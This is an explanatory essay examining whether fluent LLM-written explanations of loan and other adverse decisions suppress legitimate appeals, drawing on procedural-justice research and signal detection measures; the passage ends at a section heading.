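# Do fluent AI explanations of adverse decisions stop people from challenging wrong ones?

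## What would it mean for an explanation to suppress legitimate challenges?

An adverse decision refuses, removes or reduces something a person sought or already had, such as a loan, a welfare benefit, a medical treatment or a job. Lenders, insurers, employers and public agencies often use software to make or prepare these decisions, and the people affected usually want to know why the decision went against them. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained to produce text, like those behind chatbots, can write a fluent explanation in seconds. Some of the decisions it explains will be wrong. Testing whether its explanations make people less likely to challenge those decisions takes some care over what to count.

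Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a woman named Aisha who applies for her first mortgage. The bank's automated system turns her down because her debt-to-income ratio is too high, but the ratio is mistaken, perhaps because the bank's data are out of date. Some invented figures make the case easier to follow. Suppose Aisha earns $6,000 a month and the bank has her down for $2,820 in monthly debt payments, a ratio of 47%, where its limit is 43%. But $540 of that is a car loan she finished paying off in the spring. Her true ratio is 38%, and she ought to have the mortgage. Suppose also that the bank has an LLM write to her:

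> After carefully considering your financial position, we cannot offer you a mortgage at this time. Your debt-to-income ratio is above the range in which our customers manage their repayments comfortably, and we would not want to put you under strain. We know this is disappointing news. Many applicants in your position succeed after spending six to twelve months reducing their monthly commitments.

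The letter gives the real reason for the refusal, which was the ratio on file. But it leaves out the 47% figure and the list of debts behind it, either of which might have let Aisha see the mistake. Without them, she may well start cutting her spending.

Aisha is the decision subject, the person the decision is about, as distinct from the official or reviewer who uses the system. A wrong decision is one that a full and fair review would reverse. Hers is wrong in that sense, even though the software did what its designers intended with the data it had. Her letter is a fluent explanation, meaning that it is well written, coherent and confident, which a text can be even if it is false. It is also a faithful explanation, meaning that it names the factors that produced the decision. US credit rules require lenders to name these factors. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation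 Faithfulness* (2026) cites the official commentary, under which the reasons in a refusal notice must "relate only to those factors actually scored". LLMs can also write unfaithful explanations, which cause other problems, but Aisha's case shows that a faithful explanation does not correct a decision based on bad data.

In the letter, the bank also defends its refusal by saying it "would not want to put you under strain". This makes the letter a justification, meaning an explanation that argues the decision was right as well as describing how the bank reached it. In research on the workplace, Bobocel and Zdaniuk's *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?* (2005) defines a justification as an account in which someone accepts responsibility for an act but denies that it was as bad as the audience thinks, for instance by appealing to a higher goal or offering a more flattering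 comparison. They contrast it with an excuse, which admits that the outcome is bad but denies responsibility for it. "Our system's assessment left us no choice" would be an excuse. Huang and Grote use "justification" more broadly, to mean the case for using a model at all, given everyone it affects, but the narrower sense is more useful for studying letters to individuals.

### Challenge and recourse

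Aisha's letter ends with advice on how to do better next time. This advice is a form of recourse, which means what a person can change to get a better decision in future. Recourse leaves the past decision standing. A challenge is any attempt to get that decision changed, whether by complaint, request for review, appeal or lawsuit, and it is legitimate if the decision was wrong.

Recourse and challenges rest on different assumptions. In Huang and Grote's account, recourse presumes a cooperative setting in which the decision subject takes the decision to be sound and asks how to meet its terms. Someone who challenges a decision suspects that it contains an error, and the institution may have reasons not to help find it, such as liability or lost trust. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano make a similar point, reported in *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021), that recourse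 in the narrow sense assumes the decision was correct, while an appeal can correct a decision based on faulty or incomplete data. Lyons and colleagues add that, besides information, people need a way to contest a decision and a process for reviewing it.

The facts that help a person seek recourse often don't help them challenge a decision. For recourse, they need to know what they can change, like their savings or years of work experience. For a challenge, the most useful fact may be one they can't change, for example that the applicant would have got an interview if she had been of a different race. Huang and Grote conclude that a single explanation can't be expected to serve both purposes. In Aisha's case, following the advice with the car loan still on file would mean cutting another $240 a month to get under a limit she already meets, and the error would remain in the bank's records for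 her next application.

She would need little evidence to start a challenge. Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to overturn a decision from the lesser evidence needed to trigger a review, and they require only a serious possibility of error to contest a decision. One bank statement showing that the car loan is closed would be enough, but nothing has prompted her to look for one.

### The system that decides and the model that explains

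The software that refused Aisha and the LLM that wrote to her may be separate systems. In a common design, a statistical model estimates the chance that an applicant will default, and a threshold turns the estimate into a yes or a no. A second program then works out which inputs mattered. One popular method, SHAP, gives each input a number for how strongly it pushed the prediction and in which direction. Finally, the LLM turns these numbers into prose.

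The prompt printed in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gives the LLM little information: a description of the dataset, the three inputs with the largest SHAP values, the person's profile alongside figures for accepted applicants, and the predicted probability with its threshold. The LLM has to turn this into a narrative tailored to the individual. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) works through a similar loan refusal. The applicant's credit score of 580 (SHAP value -0.35), income of $28,000 (-0.25) and existing debt of $10,000 (-0.15) count against them, while their length of employment counts slightly in their favour (+0.10). The resulting explanation presents the credit score as the most influential factor.

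Some designs skip the attribution step and leave the LLM to infer the reasons. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) examined both arrangements and concluded that LLMs are better suited to narrating auditable attributions than to replacing the method that produces them. A person can also make the decision. Nomad Data's *Claims Correspondence*, a marketing page for insurers, offers AI drafting of denial letters once the claim handler "already knows what they want to do".

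In all these arrangements, the text comes after the decision. An LLM that receives the outcome and a summary of the inputs can't tell whether a car loan is still running, and it isn't asked to check. It will therefore produce much the same letter for Aisha as for an applicant who really owes 47% of her income. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), an audit of LLM explanations in credit risk, warns that fluency makes a credit rationale with no basis in the model more persuasive than the correct one. Only evidence from readers can settle whether fluency has that effect.

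### Naming, blaming and claiming

A person has to take several steps to get from a wrong decision to a challenge, and can stop at any of them. The standard account is Felstiner, Abel and Sarat's *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1981), which examines why so few of the wrongs people suffer reach a court or even a complaints desk. It identifies three transformations. Naming is telling oneself that an experience has been injurious. Blaming turns the injury into a grievance, because the person now holds someone else at fault and believes that something might be done about it. Claiming is voicing the grievance to whoever seems responsible and asking for a remedy. In the paper's running example, shipyard workers could name asbestosis as an injury only once they stopped taking it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave a man short of breath.

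Aisha knows that she didn't get the mortgage, but she doesn't know that the bank wronged her, and naming requires her to see that. An explanation can keep her from seeing it by making the refusal look like the ordinary consequence of true facts. An explanation that listed the debts on file would help her see it, because she would notice one that no longer exists. Felstiner and colleagues note that a failure to perceive an injury may be "externally manipulated", but it can also happen without anyone intending it, as when a bank leaves out the list of debts because it prefers short, warm letters.

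At the blaming stage, much depends on what people see as the cause. Felstiner and colleagues write that people who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as injurious, and less likely to voice a grievance if they do. Recourse advice almost inevitably places the cause with applicants, because it tells them what to change in order to succeed, such as reducing their commitments. An excuse that blames "the system" may leave applicants with a complaint but no one in particular to direct it at.

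People also tend to accept unwelcome outcomes more readily when they see procedural justice, meaning that the way the decision was made seems fair. Bobocel and Zdaniuk point out that employees seldom see the procedures behind a decision, so a manager's explanation may be the main or only thing they have to judge by. Aisha is in the same position with her bank. A courteous letter about careful consideration could persuade her that the process was fair without improving it.

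An explanation can also affect claiming. It can give a deadline and an address for appeals, bury them, or leave the impression that an appeal would be pointless. Drawing on Stewart Macaulay's study of consumer cases, Felstiner and colleagues report that lawyers often "cool out" clients, talking them out of a claim by persuading them that the grievance isn't serious, can't be remedied, or isn't worth the trouble. Letters written by an LLM could similarly discourage everyone a bank refuses, at almost no cost per person.

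Communication can also prompt challenges. After a Chicago television programme in which a woman described winning damages from the police for a strip search during a routine traffic stop, hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories. Felstiner and colleagues read this as shame turning into outrage. Their article offers a framework and takes its evidence from other people's studies, so it shows where an explanation might have an effect but not how strong that effect would be. It does contain a firm warning for anyone who wants to measure the effect: appeals records miss most of the attrition, because it happens before the person has said anything to the institution.

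Automation bias could hold people back at any of the three steps. It is the tendency to follow an automated system's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Aisha has such evidence in her loan papers.

### A measure of suppression

An explanation suppresses legitimate challenges if it lowers the share of wrong decisions that people challenge. Call that share H, and let F be the share of right decisions that people challenge. Suppose a lender issues 2,000 wrong denials and 8,000 right ones. For simplicity, assume that reviewers reverse every wrong denial that someone appeals and uphold every right one. The table compares three ways of telling applicants about a denial, using made-up appeal rates.

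| | Wrong denials appealed (H) | Right denials appealed (F) | All appeals | Appeals that succeed | Errors left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 600 (30%) | 1,200 (15%) | 1,800 | 33% | 1,400 |
| Explanation A | 400 (20%) | 800 (10%) | 1,200 | 33% | 1,600 |
| Explanation B | 800 (40%) | 320 (4%) | 1,120 | 71% | 1,200 |

Explanation A could be Aisha's letter, which soothes all applicants alike. Explanation B could be a letter that lists the 47%, the 43% limit and each debt on file, so that applicants can check the sums against what they know. Both cut appeals by more than 30%. Compared with giving no explanation, A leaves 200 more wrong denials uncorrected, while B leaves 200 fewer. So A suppresses legitimate challenges and B helps people make them, even though both reduce the appeals office's workload by about the same amount.

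H and F matter separately because of what appeals are for. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that appeals reduce mistakes cheaply because they use what litigants know about erroneous decisions, so a higher tribunal has to look at only some of the cases. This works to the extent that H exceeds F. If people appealed right and wrong denials at the same rate, the appeals would be a random sample of all denials and only one in five would succeed. With no explanation, a third succeed, so applicants know something about which denials are wrong. Explanation B helps them use that knowledge better, and 71% succeed. A lower F is also a benefit in itself, since hopeless appeals take up applicants' and the lender's time. Explanation A spares 400 people a futile appeal, but it also leads to those 200 extra errors.

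The ranking does not depend on the generous assumption that review is perfect. If reviewers caught only 80% of the wrong denials that came before them and mistakenly reversed 5% of the right ones, there would be 1,580 wrong outcomes with no explanation, 1,720 with A and 1,376 with B.

The measure also depends on its baseline. Explanation A suppresses challenges compared with no explanation. A lender that sends no explanation suppresses nothing by this definition, although it leaves 200 more errors in place than if it had sent B. An experiment that compares a fluent letter with a bare list of reasons may therefore get a different answer from one that compares the same letter with no reasons, and both answers can be correct.

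### Sensitivity and criterion

H and F show that A and B differ, and signal detection theory helps explain how. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account. In a signal detection model of denials, each applicant has some private sense of how wrong the refusal looks. That sense is stronger on average among those whom the lender wrongly refused, but the two groups overlap, because some wrongly refused applicants suspect nothing and some rightly refused applicants feel wronged. An applicant challenges the decision if the feeling passes a certain level, called the criterion. A challenge to a wrong decision is a hit, with rate H, and a challenge to a right one is a false alarm, with rate F.

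Two numbers summarise the result. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups in units of standard deviation. It measures how well people tell wrong decisions from right ones, and zero means they can't. The criterion, c, measures how much it takes to make them act, with positive values for a leaning towards not challenging. The formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

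where z turns a proportion into the matching position on a normal curve. A proportion of 50% gives z = 0, and smaller proportions give negative values. With no explanation, z(30%) is -0.524 and z(15%) is -1.036, so d′ is about 0.51 and c about 0.78. For explanation A the values are 0.44 and 1.06, and for B they are 1.50 and 1.00.

So letter A hardly changes how well applicants can spot an error. It mostly makes them less willing to act on their suspicions, as one would expect of a letter that reads the same to everybody. Letter B raises the criterion by nearly as much, so applicants are also more reluctant to appeal, but they become so much better at recognising a wrong denial that more of the wrong ones reach review. Rearranging the formulas gives z(H) = d′/2 − c, so a letter suppresses legitimate challenges, lowering H, whenever it raises c by more than half the rise in d′.

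Researchers have already applied this theory to people who work with AI. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to overseers who must detect inaccurate or unfair outputs, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking as telling good AI advice from bad. Experimental evidence also shows that the criterion can shift without a change in accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Participants who saw its recommendations were as accurate overall as those with no help, and their d′ didn't differ significantly, but they needed less evidence before declaring that a theme was there. The estimated shift in c was -0.19 for a bare recommendation and -0.34 when an explanation came with it.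 People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same criterion as the unaided group. A study that measured only accuracy would have missed this shift, although the word task was very different from a mortgage refusal and the participants had nothing at stake in the answer.

The right remedy depends on which number has moved. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. This usually happens because their criterion changes, and the remedies that followed from this finding would fail if the inspectors were instead getting worse at telling faulty items from sound ones. The opposite mismatch can also occur with letters, where printing more data may do little for applicants who already suspect an error but think an appeal is hopeless.

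In this model, d′ measures only sensitivity if both groups' feelings follow normal curves with equal spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal spread particularly suspect. Researchers can't test that assumption with yes-or-no choices and would have to ask applicants to rate how sure they are that the decision was wrong. When applied to appeals, c also combines everything that keeps people from acting, including lack of time, fear of the institution and the cost of a lawyer. Since most applicants face the choice once, d′ and c describe a population and shouldn't be read as facts about any individual's mind. The definition of suppression uses only H because H needs none of these assumptions.

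A lender that adopted explanation A would see its appeals drop by a third. If it checked how many succeeded, it would find one in three, as before, because H and F fell in the same proportion. It could reasonably suppose that clearer letters had saved everyone some trouble. Appeals would also fall if the letters had no effect and the lender halved its wrong denials. At the original rates, 1,000 wrong and 9,000 right denials produce 1,650 appeals instead of 1,800. The lender therefore can't tell from a fall in appeals alone whether its explanations suppress legitimate challenges. To find out, someone has to identify the wrong denials that nobody challenged.

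## Do people challenge decisions less when other people give them reasons?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people take bad news from judges, managers, police officers and doctors. Their central finding, the fair process effect, is that people accept a decision more readily when they think the process was fair, even if they lose. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviewed three decades of this research and found the effect in courtrooms, police stops, tax audits and workplaces, and in almost every major industrial country of North America, Asia and Europe. Even defendants with long prison sentences were more satisfied if they thought the legal process had been fair.

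If a good explanation makes a process look fair, it should lead to fewer challenges, and the evidence generally supports this. There is much less evidence on whether the people who don't challenge decisions are the ones with a good case.

The fairness of a procedure typically matters more to people when the outcome is poor, according to Brockner and Wiesenfeld's comparison of 45 studies, which MacCoun reports. But a fair procedure doesn't always mean less work for the people who run it. In the 1980s New Jersey sent car accident claims of up to $15,000 to a simple, non-binding arbitration hearing, hoping to relieve its courts. Cases took longer to close, and more of them ended in a hearing. Few of these claims would have reached trial anyway. The share settled privately fell from 92% to 45%, because people wanted the hearing. Their most common reason was to "tell my side of the story", which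 both plaintiffs and defendants rated above winning.

### Control and respect

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker, who first documented the effect, explained it in terms of control. They distinguished decision control, the power to shape the outcome directly, from process control, the power to shape the evidence and arguments. People in mediation keep decision control and give up some process control, while people in an adversarial court leave the decision to a judge but have their own side present the case. Thibaut and Walker asked American students to compare descriptions of several procedures, omitting words such as "lawyer" or "judge" that would identify the real systems, and a strong majority picked the adversarial one as the fairest. They argued that people who can't make the decision themselves want to influence the evidence and arguments because that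 improves their chances of a fair result.

Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered a different account in the late 1980s. They argued that people depend on groups and have to trust the authorities who run them, so they watch for signs of how those authorities regard them. People look for neutrality and good intentions, and they take politeness and respect as evidence of their standing. This would explain why the fair process effect is stronger among people who identify with the group the authority represents. In a survey of union members about conflicts with their supervisors, members were generally more willing to accept the supervisor's decision when the procedures were fair. This was not the case for members who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and only weakly with American society.

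When nobody will reopen a decision, a courteous refusal letter gives little to someone who wants control, but it may give a lot to someone who wants respect.

In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, students did a task whose workload the experimenter set. Some students had no say. Others heard a tentative and demanding schedule, gave their opinions, and then got a schedule closer to what they had asked for. The experimenter told a third group that his decision was final but that he would welcome their comments. He listened, then calmly repeated the decision.

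Students who had a say before the decision gave the highest ratings of fairness. But those who spoke after the final decision still rated the procedure as fairer than those who never spoke did, even though the experimenter had told them that their comments would change nothing. They also felt more in control. The control account may therefore be partly right, since a mistaken sense of control could have produced some of the effect. The researchers warned that people could come to see a patently unfair procedure as fair, and expected this to happen more easily where a decision maker hides the fact that comments have no influence.

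Lind and Kees van den Bos later proposed that people use what they know about the process as a stand-in for what they don't know about the outcome. In their experiments, having a say mattered less to participants who knew what other people had received. Most mortgage applicants don't know that. Aisha, the applicant in the previous section, was refused by a bank that counted a car loan she had already paid off. She can't compare her refusal with anyone else's, so the tone of her letter may do much to persuade her that the refusal was right. MacCoun cautions that most direct tests of this theory took place in laboratories, and that nobody knows how often their special conditions occur elsewhere.

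### Excuses, justifications and apologies

Giving reasons is only one part of a fair procedure, and researchers have studied it separately, mostly in workplaces. They classify these explanations, which they call accounts, by what the speaker admits. An excuse denies responsibility, a justification denies that the outcome is so bad, and an apology admits both responsibility and a bad outcome. If a bank wrote to Aisha, "we failed to update your records, and we are sorry", its apology would also give her grounds for a challenge.

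Bobocel and Zdaniuk suggest that each kind of account suits a different stage of a grievance. A justification should work best on people who are still deciding whether they have suffered an injury, because it presents the event in a better light. An excuse should work best on people who know they have suffered one and are deciding whom to blame. Once they have blamed someone, an apology may be the only account that helps. Bobocel and Zdaniuk present this as a conjecture and suspect that people pass through the stages too quickly for the distinctions to be sharp. If it is right, a justification would stop challenges before people conclude that anything is wrong.

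The largest summary of the workplace research is Shaw, Wild and Colquitt's *To justify or excuse?* (2003), a meta-analysis that statistically pools earlier studies, covering 54 independent samples. The researchers found that explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was and how they behaved towards the organisation afterwards. The effects were larger after unfavourable outcomes, and excuses did more good than justifications.

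Fairness theory, which Shaw and colleagues were testing, predicts this advantage of excuses over justifications. According to the theory, people who receive bad news ask whether they would have been better off had things gone differently, whether the authority could have acted otherwise, and whether it should have. They blame the authority only if they answer yes to all three. If they believe an excuse, they conclude that the authority could not have acted otherwise, so they don't blame it. A justification concedes that the authority had a choice and defends the one it made, so recipients can weigh the defence and reject it. By this reasoning, a bank that wanted fewer complaints would do better to write that its system left it no choice than to argue, as Aisha's letter does, that the refusal was for her own good.

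It is hard to say how much explanations change behaviour. In *Curiosity as a moderator of explanation effects on counterproductive outcomes*, Shaw and James describe the pooled relationship between adequate explanations and retaliation as moderate to strong. The trade magazine PLANSPONSOR reported in *Employees Prefer Excuses Over Justifications* that employees are about 43% less likely to retaliate after an unpleasant decision if they get an adequate explanation. The magazine got the figure from a news agency. According to Bobocel and Zdaniuk, retaliation in the meta-analysis covered theft, complaints, anger, blame and stress, so the 43% is not an estimate of how much complaints fall.

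The category also shows that the research set out to solve a problem for employers. Complaints and theft are both problems for an employer, so it makes sense to group them. But a complaint may be the only way for an employee to get a wrong decision corrected. In a meta-analysis that uses this category, the loss of a justified complaint counts as a success.

Some of the underlying studies were experiments, so there is good evidence that explanations cause people to react less badly. Greenberg, for example, found that employees whose pay was cut stole less after a thorough explanation. But stealing is a way to get even and doesn't reverse the pay cut, so this finding doesn't show whether the same explanation would also discourage someone from appealing a mistaken cut. The closest evidence on that comes from people who actually made claims.

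### Lawsuits, claims and rejected awards

Lind, Greenberg and colleagues (2000), in *The winding road from employee to complainant*, interviewed 996 people who had recently been fired or laid off. They asked about everything that might lead someone to sue for wrongful termination, including the money at stake. Claiming was most closely linked to how workers felt their employer had treated them at termination and how much they expected to win. In MacCoun's reading, treatment at termination had the stronger link of the two, and a stronger link than how workers felt they had been treated over their whole time at the firm.

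People who decide to sue may come to remember their dismissal as ruder than it was, which would produce the same pattern. Lind and colleagues tested for this by interviewing 163 of the workers again four months later. Their statistical model of the two rounds of interviews indicated that feelings about treatment had led to the claims, rather than the reverse. This is stronger evidence than most research in the field offers, though it comes from a small part of the original sample.

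However, the follow-up can't account for whether the claims had merit. Employers who dismiss people unlawfully may also be the ones who do it curtly and without explanation. In an invented example, 500 workers are dismissed with a respectful explanation, 25 of them unlawfully, and another 500 are dismissed curtly without one, 125 of them unlawfully. Suppose courtesy has no effect on whether people sue, so that in both groups 40% of the unlawfully dismissed workers sue, along with 4% of the rest. Then 29 of the respectfully treated workers sue, compared with 65 of the curtly treated ones. Respectful treatment is associated with less than half as many lawsuits, even though it didn't discourage any.

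A worker's expected winnings partly reflect this, since a strong case is usually worth more. But they also depend on salary and on how well the worker understands the law, and interviews with dismissed workers can't establish which dismissals were unlawful. The same limitation affects the study's estimate, reported by MacCoun, that employers could have saved $13,200 per termination by making sure workers felt they had been treated honestly and respectfully. If some of the lawsuits avoided this way would have been justified, part of that saving is money the employers owed.

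Wanberg, Bunce and Gavin (1999), in *Perceived fairness of layoffs among individuals who have been laid off*, followed laid-off workers over time. Those who had received an explanation of how and why the layoffs took place thought them fairer and had less desire to take the employer to court, even after they had found new work. But less desire to sue doesn't necessarily mean fewer lawsuits. Field studies like this one also rely on employees' own view of whether they got an adequate explanation, as Bobocel and Zdaniuk point out. If two people receive the same letter, the angrier one may report getting no explanation.

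Goldman (2001), in *Toward an understanding of employment discrimination claiming*, looked at actual claims. He surveyed 439 people at unemployment offices and found that those who thought the procedures or the outcome unfair were more likely to have claimed discrimination. Guidance from other people also had a major influence, so what friends and relatives say about a dismissal can counter the employer's account of it. To his surprise, Goldman also found that white workers were more likely to claim than minority workers. If discrimination falls mainly on minorities, whether someone claims is a poor indication of whether they have a case.

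Court-ordered arbitration offers a cleaner example of a challenge. After the hearing, either side can accept the arbitrator's award or reject it and go to trial. Lind, Kulik and colleagues (1993), in *Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution*, studied this choice among individuals and companies in federal injury and contract cases. MacCoun reports that, in data pooled across nine states, accepting the award had a path coefficient of .47 with seeing the procedure as fair and .20 with the size of the award. A path coefficient here estimates how many standard deviations one variable moves when another moves by one standard deviation and the rest of the model stays fixed. Perceived fairness was more than twice as strongly linked to acceptance as the size of the award was. Companies also relied heavily on perceived fairness, which suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on inexperience or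 hurt feelings.

But the size of an award doesn't show whether it was correct, because a small award may be right for a weak case and a large one may still fall short of the damage in a strong case. We therefore can't tell from the coefficients whether people who were satisfied with the hearing let bad awards stand. The coefficients also don't isolate the effect of reasons, since litigants were judging a whole hearing at which they could speak. Some may have decided to accept the award because a trial would cost too much, and then come to view the hearing more favorably.

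Research on medical negligence also often leaves out people who could have sued and didn't. In a survey by Vincent, Young and Phillips, patients taking legal action considered fewer than 15% of the explanations they had received satisfactory. Without a comparison with patients who didn't sue, we can't tell whether that is unusual. Levinson and colleagues addressed this by comparing recorded office visits for doctors who had faced malpractice claims and doctors who hadn't. Primary care physicians without claims explained more, spent longer with patients and encouraged them to talk. Surgeons showed no such difference. But a doctor who listens carefully may hear about a symptom that a hurried one would miss, and may face fewer claims because fewer patients come to harm. MacCoun, who describes these studies, thinks the recordings strengthen the evidence for a link between communication and claims.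 They do, but they don't show what share of injured patients sue.

Explanations probably also affect behaviour less than attitudes. Tyler and Huo asked Californians about their encounters with legal authorities. The coefficients for accepting the outcome were .46 for trust in the authority's motives, .32 for fair treatment and .09 for the fairness of the outcome itself. For a direct measure of compliance, they were .12, .06 and .07. Tyler and Huo attributed the drop to fear of punishment, which also makes people comply. Fear, cost and lack of time also influence appeals, so a letter that greatly improves survey ratings may change the number of appeals only a little.

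One randomised experiment changed the number of real challenges, although it did not concern reasons for a decision. In *Where Do My Tax Dollars Go?*, Giaccobasso, Nathan and colleagues (2025) told households how much of their property tax went to public schools. This changed their beliefs about where their money went, which in turn affected how likely they were to file a tax appeal. How a county spends the money has no bearing on whether it has valued a house correctly, so people's willingness to appeal can evidently shift for reasons unrelated to the strength of their case. A soothing letter would have to cause this kind of shift to suppress legitimate challenges.

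### When explanations make things worse

Nearly all the benefits described so far depend on recipients finding the explanation adequate and sincere. Greenberg found that thorough information and visible concern for the recipient each helped, and that the two together worked best. Explanations that lack substance can do harm. Bobocel and Zdaniuk report a 1996 experiment by Bobocel and Farrell in which observers who got an inadequate excuse for a diversity policy thought it less fair than those who got no explanation. In 2004 Skarlicki, Folger and Gee gave people bad news with a polite message or an apology but no real content. The recipients judged their treatment less fair than people who got no message, and were more likely to suspect manipulation.

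Politeness alone is therefore a poor way to keep people quiet. Aisha's letter is very polite, but it also gives a real reason, which may be enough to avoid the reaction that Skarlicki and colleagues observed. An LLM can supply both specific detail and a sympathetic tone, whereas a busy loan officer might manage only one. A written letter is at a disadvantage, though, because Shapiro and colleagues found that the features of a good explanation had more influence on how adequate people thought it was when they heard it than when they read it.

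Giving specific details also risks exposing an institution's mistake, because the recipient may spot the false entry, as Aisha might have if she had seen a list of her debts. The workplace studies couldn't detect this because they measured anger, theft and ratings of fairness, not whether people caught errors.

Not everyone wants detail, either. Shaw and James promised 233 undergraduates two points of extra credit for taking part in a study, then told them that they would get only one. They gave some students a specific reason and others a vague one, either in person or on paper. Each student sat at a desk with a holder of expensive-looking pens, and at the end the experimenter asked them to leave the pens behind and walked out. Shaw and James measured theft by counting the missing pens. As they had predicted, good explanations worked better on curious students than on incurious ones. Unexpectedly,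 good explanations made incurious students react worse. Shaw and James suggest that such people judge an explanation by simple rules of thumb instead of weighing its content. This is tentative, because the study used one sample of students and they lost only a point of extra credit.

People's past experience also affects how they respond to reasons. Davidson and Friedman found that an excuse did not reduce the sense of injustice among Black respondents who read about the mistreatment of a Black person. They attributed this to the respondents' own experience of injustice and their identification with the victim.

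A convincing explanation can also hurt the person who receives it. Several recruitment studies found that applicants who received a good explanation of their rejection had less confidence in their abilities afterwards. Bobocel and Zdaniuk suggest that people who think the selection was fair look for the cause of their failure in themselves. If the selection was actually faulty, they are left with a false belief about themselves. Martin, Parsons and Bennett found that, in a layoff, workers who had belonged to a programme that encouraged open communication with management viewed the process more favourably than other workers did but also blamed themselves more, although few in either group blamed themselves much. Explanations could plausibly suppress challenges in this way, because people who blame themselves are less likely to voice a grievance, as the previous section described.

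A fair procedure does not always make people accept a decision. In a 2001 experiment by Skitka and Houston, participants judged a criminal verdict. The fairness of the trial affected how they saw the verdict when it was unclear whether the defendant had committed the crime. But when they had independent evidence that he was innocent, they considered a conviction unfair however well the court had conducted the trial. Skitka calls such firm beliefs about the right result "moral mandates", and argues that people who hold them pay less attention to procedure.

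MacCoun finds the limit of this effect puzzling, because litigants surely feel as strongly about their own cases as students do about an imaginary defendant, yet losing litigants respond to fair treatment. The participants in the experiment may have known the truth, while most litigants only believe that they are right and can be made to doubt it. If so, an explanation has most influence over people who know nothing that contradicts it. Aisha has a statement that shows a closed loan. Whether the bank's letter can persuade her that the refusal was correct may depend on whether she looks at the statement at all, and whether she does so before or after reading the letter.

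### Manipulation and the value of acceptance

If people will accept a bad outcome when they are treated courteously and given a chance to speak, institutions can easily use courtesy to get bad outcomes accepted. MacCoun discusses this worry under the old Marxist term "false consciousness", the idea that institutions keep people ignorant of their real situation. He admits that the term is out of fashion and that scholars sound elitist when they tell ordinary people they have misunderstood their own lives. He still takes the worry seriously, partly because of what he has seen of people in authority.

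In one of his cases, the lawyers in an injury claim had agreed on a settlement without their clients present. The plaintiff's lawyer feared that she would refuse it because she wanted her day in court. So the judge put on his robe, called her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story and then agreed to the settlement. An insurance executive once asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings between customers and claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer claims would be contested.

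MacCoun connects these stories with Erving Goffman's 1952 essay on how con artists "cool the mark out", or talk a victim into accepting the loss quietly. Goffman thought shops' complaint departments did much the same. In "Let them Eat Due Process", Craig Haney argued more broadly that America's preoccupation with procedure distracts from deep inequalities. MacCoun also describes research on system justification, the tendency to see existing arrangements as legitimate even at one's own expense. In his summary, members of disadvantaged groups readily accept "placebic" explanations of their position, which have the form of a reason without the content. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that empty politeness backfires, though people may notice an empty apology more easily than an empty reason.

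Defenders of procedural justice reply that any society has to disappoint people, because there is never enough of everything and their interests conflict. If losers accept decisions made by fair procedures, the society can hold together without much coercion. Tyler has also argued that his research describes what leads people to defer to authority, not whether they should. A third reply is that adjusting to what one can't change is often a sign of mental health, as psychologists who study coping have long maintained. An applicant who really can't afford a mortgage, for example, gains nothing from months of resentment and a hopeless appeal.

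People who accept a decision have not necessarily forgotten what they wanted. Tyler, Huo and Lind found that before a decision, people preferred the procedure likely to get them the best result, but afterwards they judged the procedure by how well the authority had treated them. A critic will see the later view as a rationalisation of defeat. Tyler and his colleagues think the earlier view is the mistaken one, since people overestimate how much they care about self-interest until they have been through the process. MacCoun thinks people's views can be distorted at either point.

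These replies are persuasive when the decision is right, or when there is no right answer and somebody has to lose. They are much weaker when the decision is wrong and an appeal would correct it. Refusing Aisha doesn't settle a conflict over scarce goods, and the correct decision would better serve any purpose that her accepting the refusal would serve.

MacCoun proposes studying the dispute empirically, by comparing what people believe about a procedure with how it actually determines outcomes. Researchers can do this without first deciding which outcomes are just. He also wants them to spend less time on citizens and more on authorities, asking how authorities choose their procedures, how they describe them to the public and when they use them. The insurance executive would have been a good subject, because he planned to change how his company's meetings felt to claimants without changing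 how it decided their claims.

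## Do explanations of algorithmic decisions reduce complaints and appeals?

Most experiments on algorithmic decisions ask people to read about a refusal and rate it. In *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm*, Tomaino, Abdulhalim and colleagues (2020) changed the wording of real refusals and counted how many customers contacted the company. The algorithm blocks a purchase when it classifies the buyer as having too little money in the account. The researchers' summary in INSEAD Knowledge, *How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them*, describes the company as an e-commerce platform, but MSI's announcement of a talk on the study, also titled *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm*, describes it as a financial service provider.

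The company normally told customers only that it had blocked the purchase "due to customer-related issues". In every seventh refusal, the researchers added that the company blocked such purchases "to ensure the financial well-being of our customers". The study covered 16,399 refused purchases, averaging about $164, so roughly 2,340 customers got the added explanation. Every customer who got the standard message contacted customer support. Those who got the added explanation were 7.4% less likely to do so, so about 170 of them didn't contact support.

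The extra sentence is a justification, much like the line in Aisha's letter about not wanting to put her under strain. Nothing in it could help a customer spot a mistake. Someone with $2,000 in the account and a blocked purchase of $164 would learn that the company cares about their finances, but not that it thinks they are short of money. A revised version of *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* acknowledges in its abstract that explanations of purpose leave out how the algorithm works, information that might help customers get a refusal reversed.

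### A baseline of 100%

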